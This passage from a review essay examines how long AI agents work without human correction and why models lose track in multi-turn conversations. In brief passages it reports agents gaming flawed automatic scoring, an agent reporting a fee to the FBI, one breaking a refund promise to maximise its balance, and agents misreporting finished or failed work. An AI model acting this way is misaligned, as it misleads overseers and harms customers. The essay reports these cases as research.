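These papers show that small models can learn to use information scattered across a conversation without reminders. *Found in Conversation* adapted a trained model to each new kind of task in at most six hours on a single graphics processor. None of the papers trained a leading commercial model, so they don't show how much of the remaining loss in such models the same training would remove.

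### Restating a goal and finding one out

Most of these remedies restate or reorganise what the user has already said, which software could in principle do without a person's help during the conversation. They count as outside correction only in the loose sense, because they add nothing to the full transcript. Sharded tests suit them well, since the user has always supplied every necessary fact by the last turn.

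For the same reason, they preserve the user's mistakes. Suppose the user planning dinner for six types "eight guests" in the first message. SNOWBALL would repeat the number in every turn, a good summary would keep it, and a well-trained model would plan eight portions. The scripted reminders in the previous section, such as A-anchor, don't check whether the goal is right either. Zheng and colleagues warn that training a model to hold on to requirements could also make harmful objectives more persistent.

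Software can recover from a user's mistake if the user notices and corrects it. In a small test, *Found in Conversation* had the simulated user state false values and correct them later. The trained Llama 3.1 8B solved 69.5% of these conversations, compared with 71.0% when the user made no mistakes. But if the user never corrects a false value, there may be nothing in the conversation to show that it is wrong.

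Models that hold back or ask questions can also detect that information is missing, but they still need a way to get it. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* assumes that the user will volunteer every necessary fact, and its method doesn't teach the model to ask. The Mediator proposed in *Intent Mismatch* instead tries to infer what a user means from past interactions. A dinner-planning app could likewise look up the number of guests in the user's calendar, but if the invitation isn't there, it has to ask.

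## How long can models now work without a person correcting them?

The best models can now finish some software tasks that would take a skilled person about a working week, without anyone correcting them. A model has also solved open mathematics problems from a single prompt. The claim that a person must re-anchor a model is therefore false for tasks where a program can check the result. On work that needs judgement, models still do worse than human professionals, though drift may not be the main reason.

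### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how much a model can do unaided is the 50% time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours.

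METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, working through many steps until it finishes or reaches a limit. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

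*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50% whatever the value of *b*. With *h* = 10 hours and *b* = 1, the chance reaches 80% only for tasks of 2.5 hours or less, and 99% only for tasks of about six minutes. A model with a long 50% horizon can therefore still fail quite often at much shorter work.

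The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can complete, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model can't get a long horizon by doing many short jobs in a row, since METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that can be understood only by remembering earlier attempts, so an agent that lost track of those attempts would probably fail.

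METR's results also give a clue to why agents fail. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If runs went off course at random and at a constant rate, as in LeCun's formula, nearly all these tasks would have mixed results. An agent with even odds on each run would succeed six times out of six on only one task in 64. Most failures therefore depended on the task, not on bad luck during the run. GPT-5 may have lacked a necessary skill, or some tasks may have led it off course in the same way every time.

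### From minutes to a working week

The first five estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
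| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

By early 2026, the best models could do nearly all the tasks in the suite, so METR needed harder ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

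The growth in time horizons is better established than their exact lengths. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. The human times in the November update are also mostly estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the earlier results under different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter.

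When tasks take people ten times as long, they don't always get harder for models by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for models than two-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

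Agents also sometimes exploit flaws in automatic scoring to pass a test. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of passing runs to be illegitimate. METR uses software to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. The reviewers correct scores after the run and don't help the agent during it, but their findings show that a flawed automatic check can keep an agent working towards the wrong thing.

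### A simulated year in business

METR's tasks have an end, but Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, tests whether an agent can pursue one simple goal for as long as the simulation lasts. The agent manages a vending machine and tries to make money. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders stock by email and sets prices.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) reported runs of more than 20 million tokens. The agent saw only the most recent 30,000 tokens and had to keep notes on everything else. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218, while a person who tried the task once reached $844. But every model had runs that broke down, and these rarely recovered. In one, Sonnet believed an order had arrived when it hadn't, decided the business had failed, and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a financial crime. The breakdowns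 had no clear connection to when the context filled up.

The simulation could have corrected Sonnet's mistake, since it would have shown the agent that the goods weren't in stock and, later, that they had arrived. This counts as outside correction in the strict sense because it adds information the transcript lacks, but the agent didn't use it well enough to recover.

Later models could stay on the task for a simulated year without a person reminding them of it. In November 2025, Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a full year. Gemini 3 Pro finished with $5,478 on average, and Andon Labs saw no sign that its performance declined over the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018 in February 2026. These sums aren't comparable with earlier Vending-Bench results because the rules changed. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn roughly $63,000, so the agents were still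 mediocre at business.

Opus 4.6 also showed a problem with giving a model only a numerical goal. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay, which was consistent with the stated goal, though a real owner would probably have objected.

### Open problems from a single prompt

The clearest cases of long work without human correction are in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had solved or made progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. So in most cases nobody restated the goal or pointed out a mistake while the model was working.

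The model made progress on about 9% of the problems. A failed attempt does little harm, since the researchers can discard it and keep the ones that worked. The model may well have drifted on some of the other 91%, but that would matter only if people couldn't tell the good manuscripts from the bad. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), from the news site Retraction Watch, reports that a sign error led to the withdrawals, so OpenAI's checks before publication weren't perfect.

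In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. The theorem implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The company's research system, which used a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof checker Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

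A three-day run gives a model far more opportunity to drift than an evening spent planning a dinner. Two features of the task reduce this risk. The first is that the problem has a precise statement that fully defines success and doesn't change. The software can show the model this statement again at any time, whereas a list of dinner requirements can go out of date if the user remembers an allergy partway through.

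The other is the proof checker Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. It can therefore reject an argument that the model would accept. Unlike a model checking its own work, Lean doesn't share the model's training or read its transcript. An agent that uses Lean during a run can find a faulty step and try another one, which raises the repair rate. If Lean is used only at the end, it can't help correct errors during the run, but it can show whether the run produced a valid proof.

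About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The other 55% stated the problem precisely, but readers had to judge the arguments themselves or formalise them first.

Even with Lean, people still have to choose the problem and make sure that the formal version means the same as the original. If a translation into Lean leaves out a condition, the checker will accept a proof of the wrong theorem. But people can do this work before or after the run, so it isn't re-anchoring within the conversation. For problems like these, an outside anchor is useful, but it doesn't have to be human.

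### A software project in 391 sessions

Most software projects lack a full specification to check against, so a person usually steps in more often. Zhang and Song (2026), in *Written by AI, Managed by AI*, describe a project that took 391 sessions over about a month. One person, the owner, worked with two AI roles, a "Chief-of-Staff" and a developer, to restructure about 80,000 lines of code in 506 files. The owner wrote none of the code. The AI read a file describing the project's state at the start of each session and updated it at the end, so the owner never had to explain the project again.

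The owner still had to correct the work. The AI had invented more and more codes, such as "D-139", for tasks and rules, and the instructions for the Chief-of-Staff had grown to 308 lines. In one session, the AI took the label TD-01, which stood for a shared library, to mean a plugin, and the error spread to 13 labels in different files. In session 215, it reported that a proposal was complete, but the owner searched the files and found that it had never created the necessary structure.

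Zhang and Song blame the codes and old discussions left in the context. After about session 222, the project moved to plain-language notes and separated the current state from the historical log. The instructions shrank by about 75%. None of the nine failures of this kind that Zhang and Song had confirmed before the change recurred in the next 150 or so sessions, and the owner made corrections 33% less often.

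This is a single case with no comparison group, reported by people who were promoting the method and who defined the failure themselves. The project had also moved from design to development around the same time, which could have changed how often the AI needed correcting. An AI model wrote the paper's text, though Zhang and Song say the data come from the session records.

The AI in this case was also far from working unattended. Zhang and Song classified 1,242 messages from the owner, an average of at least three per session. Corrections per unit of work fell by 33%, so about two-thirds remained. Still, some of those corrections didn't need a person. In session 215, the owner found that the structure was missing by running an ordinary text-search command, which a script could have run every time the AI reported that something was finished.

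### Work without a reliable check

Whether a research idea is worth pursuing can't be checked with a search command, the way a missing file can, so METR's November update included a few tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There has been some progress on the evaluation task. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while every model was clearly below it a year earlier.

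The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own everyday work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a repeat in November with six models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%, but none of the six met the full standard on any task.

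In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the key findings. In one example from October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, much as a model in a sharded conversation comes to treat its own guess as a fact. A program could have counted the empty answers, but judging whether they are a result or a mistake requires knowing the purpose of the experiment.

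A second model may not be able to replace the person here. Epoch also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, so a model reviewing another model's output could approve faults that a colleague would reject. This somewhat supports Tolkachev's argument that models share blind spots, although preferring one's own work isn't quite the same as sharing another model's errors.

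OpenAI's figures on its own research are similarly mixed. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) says the four to eight hours were the agents' working time, which would make the tasks considerably larger.

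Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. Code is supposed to be easy to check, so these failures show that a task can be checkable in principle and still be hard. The agent has to be capable of it, and someone has to have written tests that cover what matters.

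Benchmarks with automatic scoring can therefore overstate how well models do ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's chart. Faisal gives Naam's figures for an 80% success rate as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The chart-based estimates were roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer. Naam had to convert scores from a general index of AI ability into time horizons to get these estimates, so they weren't direct measurements. Employees may also give agents unclear or impossible tasks, which METR tries to exclude.

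None of these figures measures how often the agents drifted. People may have intervened to remind an agent of its goal, but also to supply a missing fact, fix a bug or approve the next step. Epoch's results are also ambiguous, because a poor graphic may reflect poor taste rather than drift. Current models usually still need a person to judge and repair their work when no reliable check exists, but nobody has shown that losing track of the goal is the main reason.

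The set of tasks that need a person's correction also changes over time. Epoch removed making a basic chart from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch has since partly automated chart-making in its daily work.

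## Is there something only the user can supply?

Only the user can supply a wish that they haven't expressed and nobody could infer. Even a perfect model would sometimes have to ask, as a human caterer would. This need is permanent, but it can't explain most of the performance loss in sharded conversations, where the user has stated every fact by the end. Reminding a model of a wish the user has already stated is a different task, and software can often do it.

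### A choice between two desserts

Suppose the user planning dinner for six asks for a festive dessert. It could be hot or cold, fruit or chocolate, and one large dessert or six small ones. That makes eight possible wishes, all equally likely at first. Earlier in the conversation, the user mentioned that the oven will be busy all evening and that one guest dislikes chocolate. The model can therefore rule out six of the eight, leaving one large cold fruit dessert or six small ones.

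If nothing in the conversation favours either, the best guess is right half the time. A model a thousand times larger would do no better, because the limit comes from the context and not from the model. In general, for a context *C* and possible wishes *i*, no model can expect to be right more often than

max *P*(*i* | *C*)

which is the probability of the likeliest wish. The uncertainty that remains is the entropy

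*H* = −Σ *P*(*i* | *C*) log₂ *P*(*i* | *C*)

Identifying one of eight equally likely wishes takes 3 bits of information, and identifying one of two takes 1 bit. The answer to a yes-or-no question provides 1 bit when yes and no are equally likely, so asking whether the user wants one large dessert is enough to decide between two wishes.

A better model still helps up to this limit. A weak model that misses the remark about the oven must choose among four possible wishes and is right a quarter of the time. If 90% of hosts prefer one large dessert, a model can be right 90% of the time by guessing that. But no model can do better without more information about this particular host.

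Asking isn't always worth the user's time. If a wrong guess wastes ten minutes and a question takes one, a model that guesses right half the time would waste five minutes on average by guessing, so it should ask. If it guesses right 95% of the time, guessing wastes only half a minute on average, so it should guess.

The user's answer counts as outside correction in the strict sense because it adds information that the transcript lacks. Other people can sometimes supply such information; a guest, for example, can describe their own allergy. But only the user can settle a matter of the user's choice. A model that knew the user well might predict the choice correctly 99 times out of 100, but the user could still say no, and the prediction would then be wrong however good the evidence for it.

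### Wishes that don't exist yet

Asking users what they want doesn't help if they haven't decided. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants a personal essay with "a unique tone" but can't say which. The model writes an emotional draft, which feels like too much, and then a cooler one, which feels too distant. The user realises only after several more turns that they want something restrained but still revealing. The model couldn't have found this preference in a calendar or a record of past conversations, because the user hadn't formed it yet.

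Kim and colleagues trained two small models to help with such requests. They built simulated users whose wishes form a tree, from broad ones such as "includes an animal" to specific ones such as "includes a tabby cat". A user can state only the wishes it has discovered, and it discovers a more specific one when a reply raises it or shows an example that fits it. The models received a point for each discovery and lost up to a point for long replies.

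On creative writing, the training raised Qwen3-8B's discovery score to 45.2, compared with 39.0 with only a prompt to help users work out what they want. The same prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on all three tasks, because Llama mainly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer rather than offering concrete options, which worked better.

The evidence from real people is weaker. In a study with 75 participants, 84% of those who used the trained model rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model. That is a difference of one person if the three groups were the same size.

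Kim and colleagues found a genuine reversal of preference in only four of the 75 conversations, so most participants were refining what they wanted. But the sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and a month-long project would give people more time to change their minds. When a user does change the goal, a model that keeps pursuing the original one is making a mistake. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how long an agent takes to adapt to a new goal, as well as whether it completes the task.

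A model that offers options can also influence what the user wants. The simulated users in *DiscoverLLM* can only discover wishes that the researchers gave them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may start with no direction at all, which would give the model more influence over the result. Users would still have the final say, but they might be approving an idea that came from the model.

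### Does missing information explain the sharded loss?

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (February 2026) uses the information argument to explain why models do worse in sharded conversations. It splits performance into two parts:

*P*(*R* | *C*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *I*) × *P*(*I* | *C*)

where *R* is the reply, *I* the user's intention and *C* the context, and the sum runs over all possible intentions. *P*(*I* | *C*) describes how well the model infers what the user wants, and *P*(*R* | *I*) how well it carries that out. If a model infers the right intention 60% of the time and then solves the task 95% of the time, it succeeds about 57% of the time, apart from lucky hits.

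According to the paper, models remain good at carrying out tasks in a conversation but get worse at inferring intentions, because users leave things out. The model fills the gaps with what an average user would mean. A larger model only learns the average user better, so the paper calls the ambiguity "strictly unresolvable via scaling alone".

This is correct at the beginning of a sharded conversation. After the first message of the snowball problem, no model can know that Jay wants 60 snowballs. But by the last turn, the user has stated that number and every other fact. Giving the model the same facts in a single message nearly restores its score, so missing information can't explain the loss. *Intent Mismatch* later acknowledges that the model "usually has access to the raw information".

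A more plausible version of the argument is that users' messages can be ambiguous. For example, "He makes 20 an hour" could add a detail to an answer the user accepts or correct a wrong one. *Intent Mismatch* suggests that models often take such a fragment as confirmation and continue from their earlier assumption. But a model could learn to interpret these messages better, so missing information doesn't make this misunderstanding unavoidable.

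The formula also assumes that the reply doesn't depend on the transcript once the model knows the intention, but other experiments contradict this. Huang and colleagues found a model carrying over a setting from its old code even though the user's new request was clear. Because the formula omits this kind of error, it counts some losses caused by the model's own earlier replies as misunderstanding.

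### Is the loss a constant 60%?

*Intent Mismatch* cites a "strikingly constant" performance degradation of about 60% across models in the original sharded experiment as evidence that scaling doesn't help. But the 60% is the share of performance the models kept. In the table published by Laban and colleagues, the 15 models retained between 50.5% and 66.1% of their single-message scores in sharded conversations, with an average of 61%. The average loss was therefore 39%, and it ranged from 34% to nearly 50% across models, so it wasn't very constant. The introduction to *Intent Mismatch* gives a different figure for the degradation, approximately 30%.

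Even a constant loss across models wouldn't prove that a limit exists. The paper suggests that all the models lose about the same amount because developers train them on similar data and towards similar goals. If so, the loss results from current training, which developers can change.

The paper's results do support the narrower point that newer models don't necessarily lose less. GPT-5.2 lost 47% of its single-message score, compared with 38% for the much older GPT-4o-mini.

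### What the Mediator adds

*Intent Mismatch* proposes a software remedy. A model called the Mediator reads the conversation and writes a complete request in the user's voice, and a second model, the Assistant, answers it. The Mediator follows a short list of rules written by another component, the Refiner, which compares failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks. The researchers gave the Refiner five examples from each of four tasks and removed those examples from the test.

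| Model | Single message | Sharded | Sharded with Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The paper lists 92.7 as GPT-5.2's average for single messages, but the model's four task scores average 91.1. With the corrected figure, the Mediator recovered between 57% and 62% of each model's loss.

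The Mediator's rules are supposed to capture how a particular user expresses things, so that the software can work out what that user has left unsaid. The experiment doesn't test this, because it uses the same kind of simulated user throughout. The published sample rules mostly have the Mediator collect the facts the user gave, ignore the AI's replies, and end with the user's original question. The Assistant also works from the rewritten request, so its earlier replies no longer interfere. The Mediator's success is therefore further evidence that the facts were already in the transcript.

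How the software restates those facts makes a large difference. With GPT-4o-mini, a plain summary raised the sharded score from 53.6 to only 54.7, and Mem0, a memory tool that stores facts about the user and retrieves them later, raised it to 56.5.

### Do models ask when something is missing?

When the transcript lacks a fact, the model can ask for it, but older models rarely did. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten of them on 1,000 questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. One was "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each of three films. Most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous, but when simply asked the questions, the models nearly always answered them. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

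Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so their awareness of ambiguity was less impressive than it sounds. Still, they could have asked for clarification much more often than they did. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards answers that look helpful and so discourages clarifying questions. *Intent Mismatch* similarly describes guessing early as a rational response to such training.

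Newer models ask more questions, but how often they ask varies widely. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran three models on 100 sessions each of office tasks with missing details. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Sonnet did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the work, when much of it may already have been based on a guess. Coding agents may already ask fairly readily in everyday use. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an Anthropic study, reports that on complex tasks Claude Code stops to ask more often than people interrupt it.

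Agents that ask more questions do not necessarily ask useful ones. *PersonaCUABench* (October 2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personas. On tasks that involve finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while every other model asked in 5% or fewer. Of the 609 questions the agents asked across all tasks and models, only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

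Asking about a missing requirement didn't ensure that agents met it either. On the information tasks, they asked in 33 cases and eventually met the requirement in only ten. When the original request included the same requirements, agents met 61% of them. The simulated users were partly responsible, because 9% of their answers conflicted with the task.

*LHAW* (2026), a benchmark that removes details from long tasks, also suggests that the quality of questions matters. It found that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked too little in 31% of theirs. The most common fault across all models was poor wording, typically several questions packed into one.

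Developers can train models to ask better questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, hides gaps and contradictions in coding and database tasks so that an agent discovers them only as it works. When leading models had to decide for themselves whether to ask, none performed nearly as well as it did with full information. But reinforcement learning improved both the questions and the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter model, and training on one kind of task also helped on the other. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask only relevant questions that users could answer did as well as GPT-5 on software tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

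The tendency of language models to guess instead of asking is not permanent, but they will always need an answer from the user when the missing information exists only in the user's mind or the user has not yet made a choice.

### Who does the work of understanding?

Asking for clarification is part of grounding, which is how speakers check and establish that they understand each other. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models do this. The data came from logs of WildChat and Bing Chat, two services that used OpenAI models, and from MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues in which a person plays the assistant.

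In the chatbot logs, models made a clarifying move in 2% of their turns and users in 6% of theirs. The paper's headline finding that models are a third as likely as people to start a clarification comes from these figures. But the people in this comparison are the models' users, who have more to clarify when a model misunderstands them. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so the models' rate was not unusually low by that standard.

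Other differences were larger. Chatbot users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models did, while MultiWOZ users asked 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. Models also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. Shaikh and colleagues warn that the tasks differ between the three collections, so some of these gaps may reflect what people were trying to do. The logs also come from older models.

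Shaikh and colleagues built a benchmark called RIFTS from about 1,700 real opening messages to test whether models ask questions at the right time. Some messages, such as a snippet of code with no instructions, call for a question. Others are complete, and a question would get in the way. The tested models handled 96% of the complete requests correctly but took the initiative in only 2% of the cases that called for it.

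The researchers trained a small model to predict from a user's message whether trouble would follow. When it predicted trouble, the software added an instruction telling the language model to ask a question. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score to 54%, about twice that of the best unaided model. However, the researchers had used predictors of the same type to choose the test messages, so the method would probably help less elsewhere.

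Interviews with practitioners also suggest that people do most of this work at present. In *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 designers, developers and other practitioners in large technology organisations. They distinguish three ways of working with a model:

- **One-shot assistance.** The user makes a request, such as for a summary, and fixes the result afterwards.
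- **Weak collaboration.** The exchange goes back and forth like teamwork, but the user has to find out what went wrong and steer the model back.
- **Grounded collaboration.** The system states its assumptions and makes misunderstandings visible, so the user has less to repair.

The practitioners moved towards the third by splitting work into smaller stages, asking the model to restate its assumptions, and planning how to undo mistakes. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the design of the work as well as in the model. Their study, a short conference poster, gives no counts, so it can't show how common each pattern is, but it does show why a busy exchange of messages is weak evidence of shared understanding.

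### Do the limits lie in the architecture?

Two conceptual papers go further and argue that present systems can't be full partners in a conversation. In *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the philosophers Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025) start from common ground, the information that speakers assume they share and update as they talk. From this they derive CONTEXT-ALIGN, a set of eleven requirements for a model. For example, a model should accept a correction without making the user restate everything, point out misunderstandings, and let users check how it understands the situation.

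According to Sterken and Kirkpatrick, a model that retains too little of a conversation loses the thread, while one that retains too much may mix up separate topics. It might, for instance, answer a question about a bill with steps for fixing a software bug the user mentioned earlier. They also argue that prompting is a poor substitute for common ground, because the user has to set out the roles, audience and purpose alone, like a director staging a play. Training adds another problem by giving the model a fixed manner that doesn't adapt to the occasion. They are inclined to consider these limitations "insurmountable in principle, although they might not be".

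The dilemma is a trade-off, though, and doesn't make success impossible. People also have to decide what to carry over from one topic to the next, and a harness can keep the bill and the bug in separate records. The complaint that models have a fixed manner fits poorly with the finding that they take on assigned characters and respond strongly to the latest message. Sterken and Kirkpatrick call for new architectures, but several of their suggestions could work with existing ones. A model could ask which of two conflicting instructions matters more, or confirm which region the user's question is about.

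Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, asks whether a model remains the same conversational partner over time. To pass the test, a model would need all five of these: memory that prioritizes what matters, lasting goals, self-correction without prompting, a stable voice and stable views, and a consistent role. Natangelo argues that a model that starts afresh with every reply can't meet these conditions at any scale. In this view, putting stored notes back into the context doesn't count as memory, because "re-reading a diary every few seconds is not a sign of memory".

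In one example, a user has favism, an inherited condition in which some drugs can destroy red blood cells. The condition is in the system's saved notes, but the model suggests aspirin and, after the user objects, an antibiotic with the same risk. Such a failure would be serious, but a program that checks every suggested drug against the user's conditions could prevent it without any change to the model. The user is just as safe if the system looks up the condition each time as if it remembers it, as long as it does so reliably.

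The paper proposes a concept but doesn't report measurements or set a passing score. Natangelo also leaves open the possibility that a future stateless system could pass. If the argument is right, current systems lack a lasting internal state, which engineers would have to build. A user who keeps reminding the model would only be compensating for the missing state.

### New wishes and lost ones

Suppose a user's first message says that one guest can't eat nuts. If the user later writes "six small desserts, please" or "remember that one guest can't eat nuts," either message steers the model, but the first adds a new choice while the second corrects the model's failure to act on what it was already told. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a careful reader of the whole transcript up to that point would have known what the user wanted.

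In any dialogue, users have to supply their new wishes. The same host would have to tell a human caterer how many desserts to make, and nobody would conclude that the caterer had lost track of the conversation. The information argument shows that users will always have to do this, but not that they will always have to repeat the allergy, since they have already supplied that information.

Some messages are hard to classify. If the host sets a budget and later asks for "something more festive", a careful reader of the transcript couldn't know whether the dessert may exceed the budget. The host's answer would therefore be new information, even though it concerns an old constraint. If the host typed "eight guests" by mistake, correcting it to six would also supply new information.

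A model's question can also make the user seem to be adding a new wish when they are restoring one the model has lost. If the model asks in the seventh turn whether any of the guests have allergies, it sounds attentive, but the host has to repeat what they said in the first message. Over half of the questions in *PersonaCUABench* concerned something the user had already stated. Some of these may have been sensible requests for confirmation, but a model that asked them because it had lost track would be relying on the user to restore the context.

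## Does a person in the conversation keep it on course?

A person can keep a conversation on course only if they judge it by something outside it, and they can gradually lose that independence. Users can lead models to abandon correct answers by suggesting wrong ones, and a long conversation with an agreeable chatbot can mislead the user along with the model. The argument for human re-anchoring assumes that the user does not drift with the model.

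### People correct each other all the time

In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues studied informal conversations between friends and relatives in 12 languages, including English, Mandarin and Argentine Sign Language. They counted how often a listener signalled trouble with something the other person had just said, so that the speaker could fix it. They found 2,053 cases in 48.5 hours, about one every 1.4 minutes. Excluding repeated attempts at the same problem, 95% of cases came within about four minutes of the previous one.

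Listeners in all 12 languages used the same basic signals. They could say "Huh?" without specifying the problem, ask about one part of the sentence with "Who?", or offer an interpretation for the speaker to confirm, such as "She had a boy?" They usually chose the most specific signal they could, although "Huh?" would have taken less effort. On average, the signal and the fix together were no longer than the original utterance.

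Conversations between people therefore need frequent correction too. But most of these repairs concern something the listener misheard or misunderstood a moment earlier, whereas drift departs from something the speakers may have settled an hour ago. People also share the work of keeping a common understanding, since either can notice a problem, while in chats with a model the user has often had to do most of it. Even between people, repair seems to be harder in writing. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that users often start a repair without completing it.

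### When the user's suggestion is wrong

A user's intervention helps only if the user is right or the model can detect the user's error. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with multiple-choice medical questions. The model first chooses between the correct answer and a wrong one. If it chooses correctly, the next message presents another wrong option and lets the model keep its answer or switch. This repeats until the model switches or the options run out.

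In a second version, the researchers removed the correct answer, so the model should choose "none of the above" and keep that answer. In a third, they tested whether a model that had rejected one wrong option would accept the correct answer when it came up next, and how often it accepted another wrong option instead.

The table shows results for six of the 17 models on difficult real cases from the JAMA medical journals, in per cent:

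| Model | Correct with all options at once | Correct answer kept to the end | "None of the above" kept to the end | Wrong suggestion accepted | Right suggestion accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
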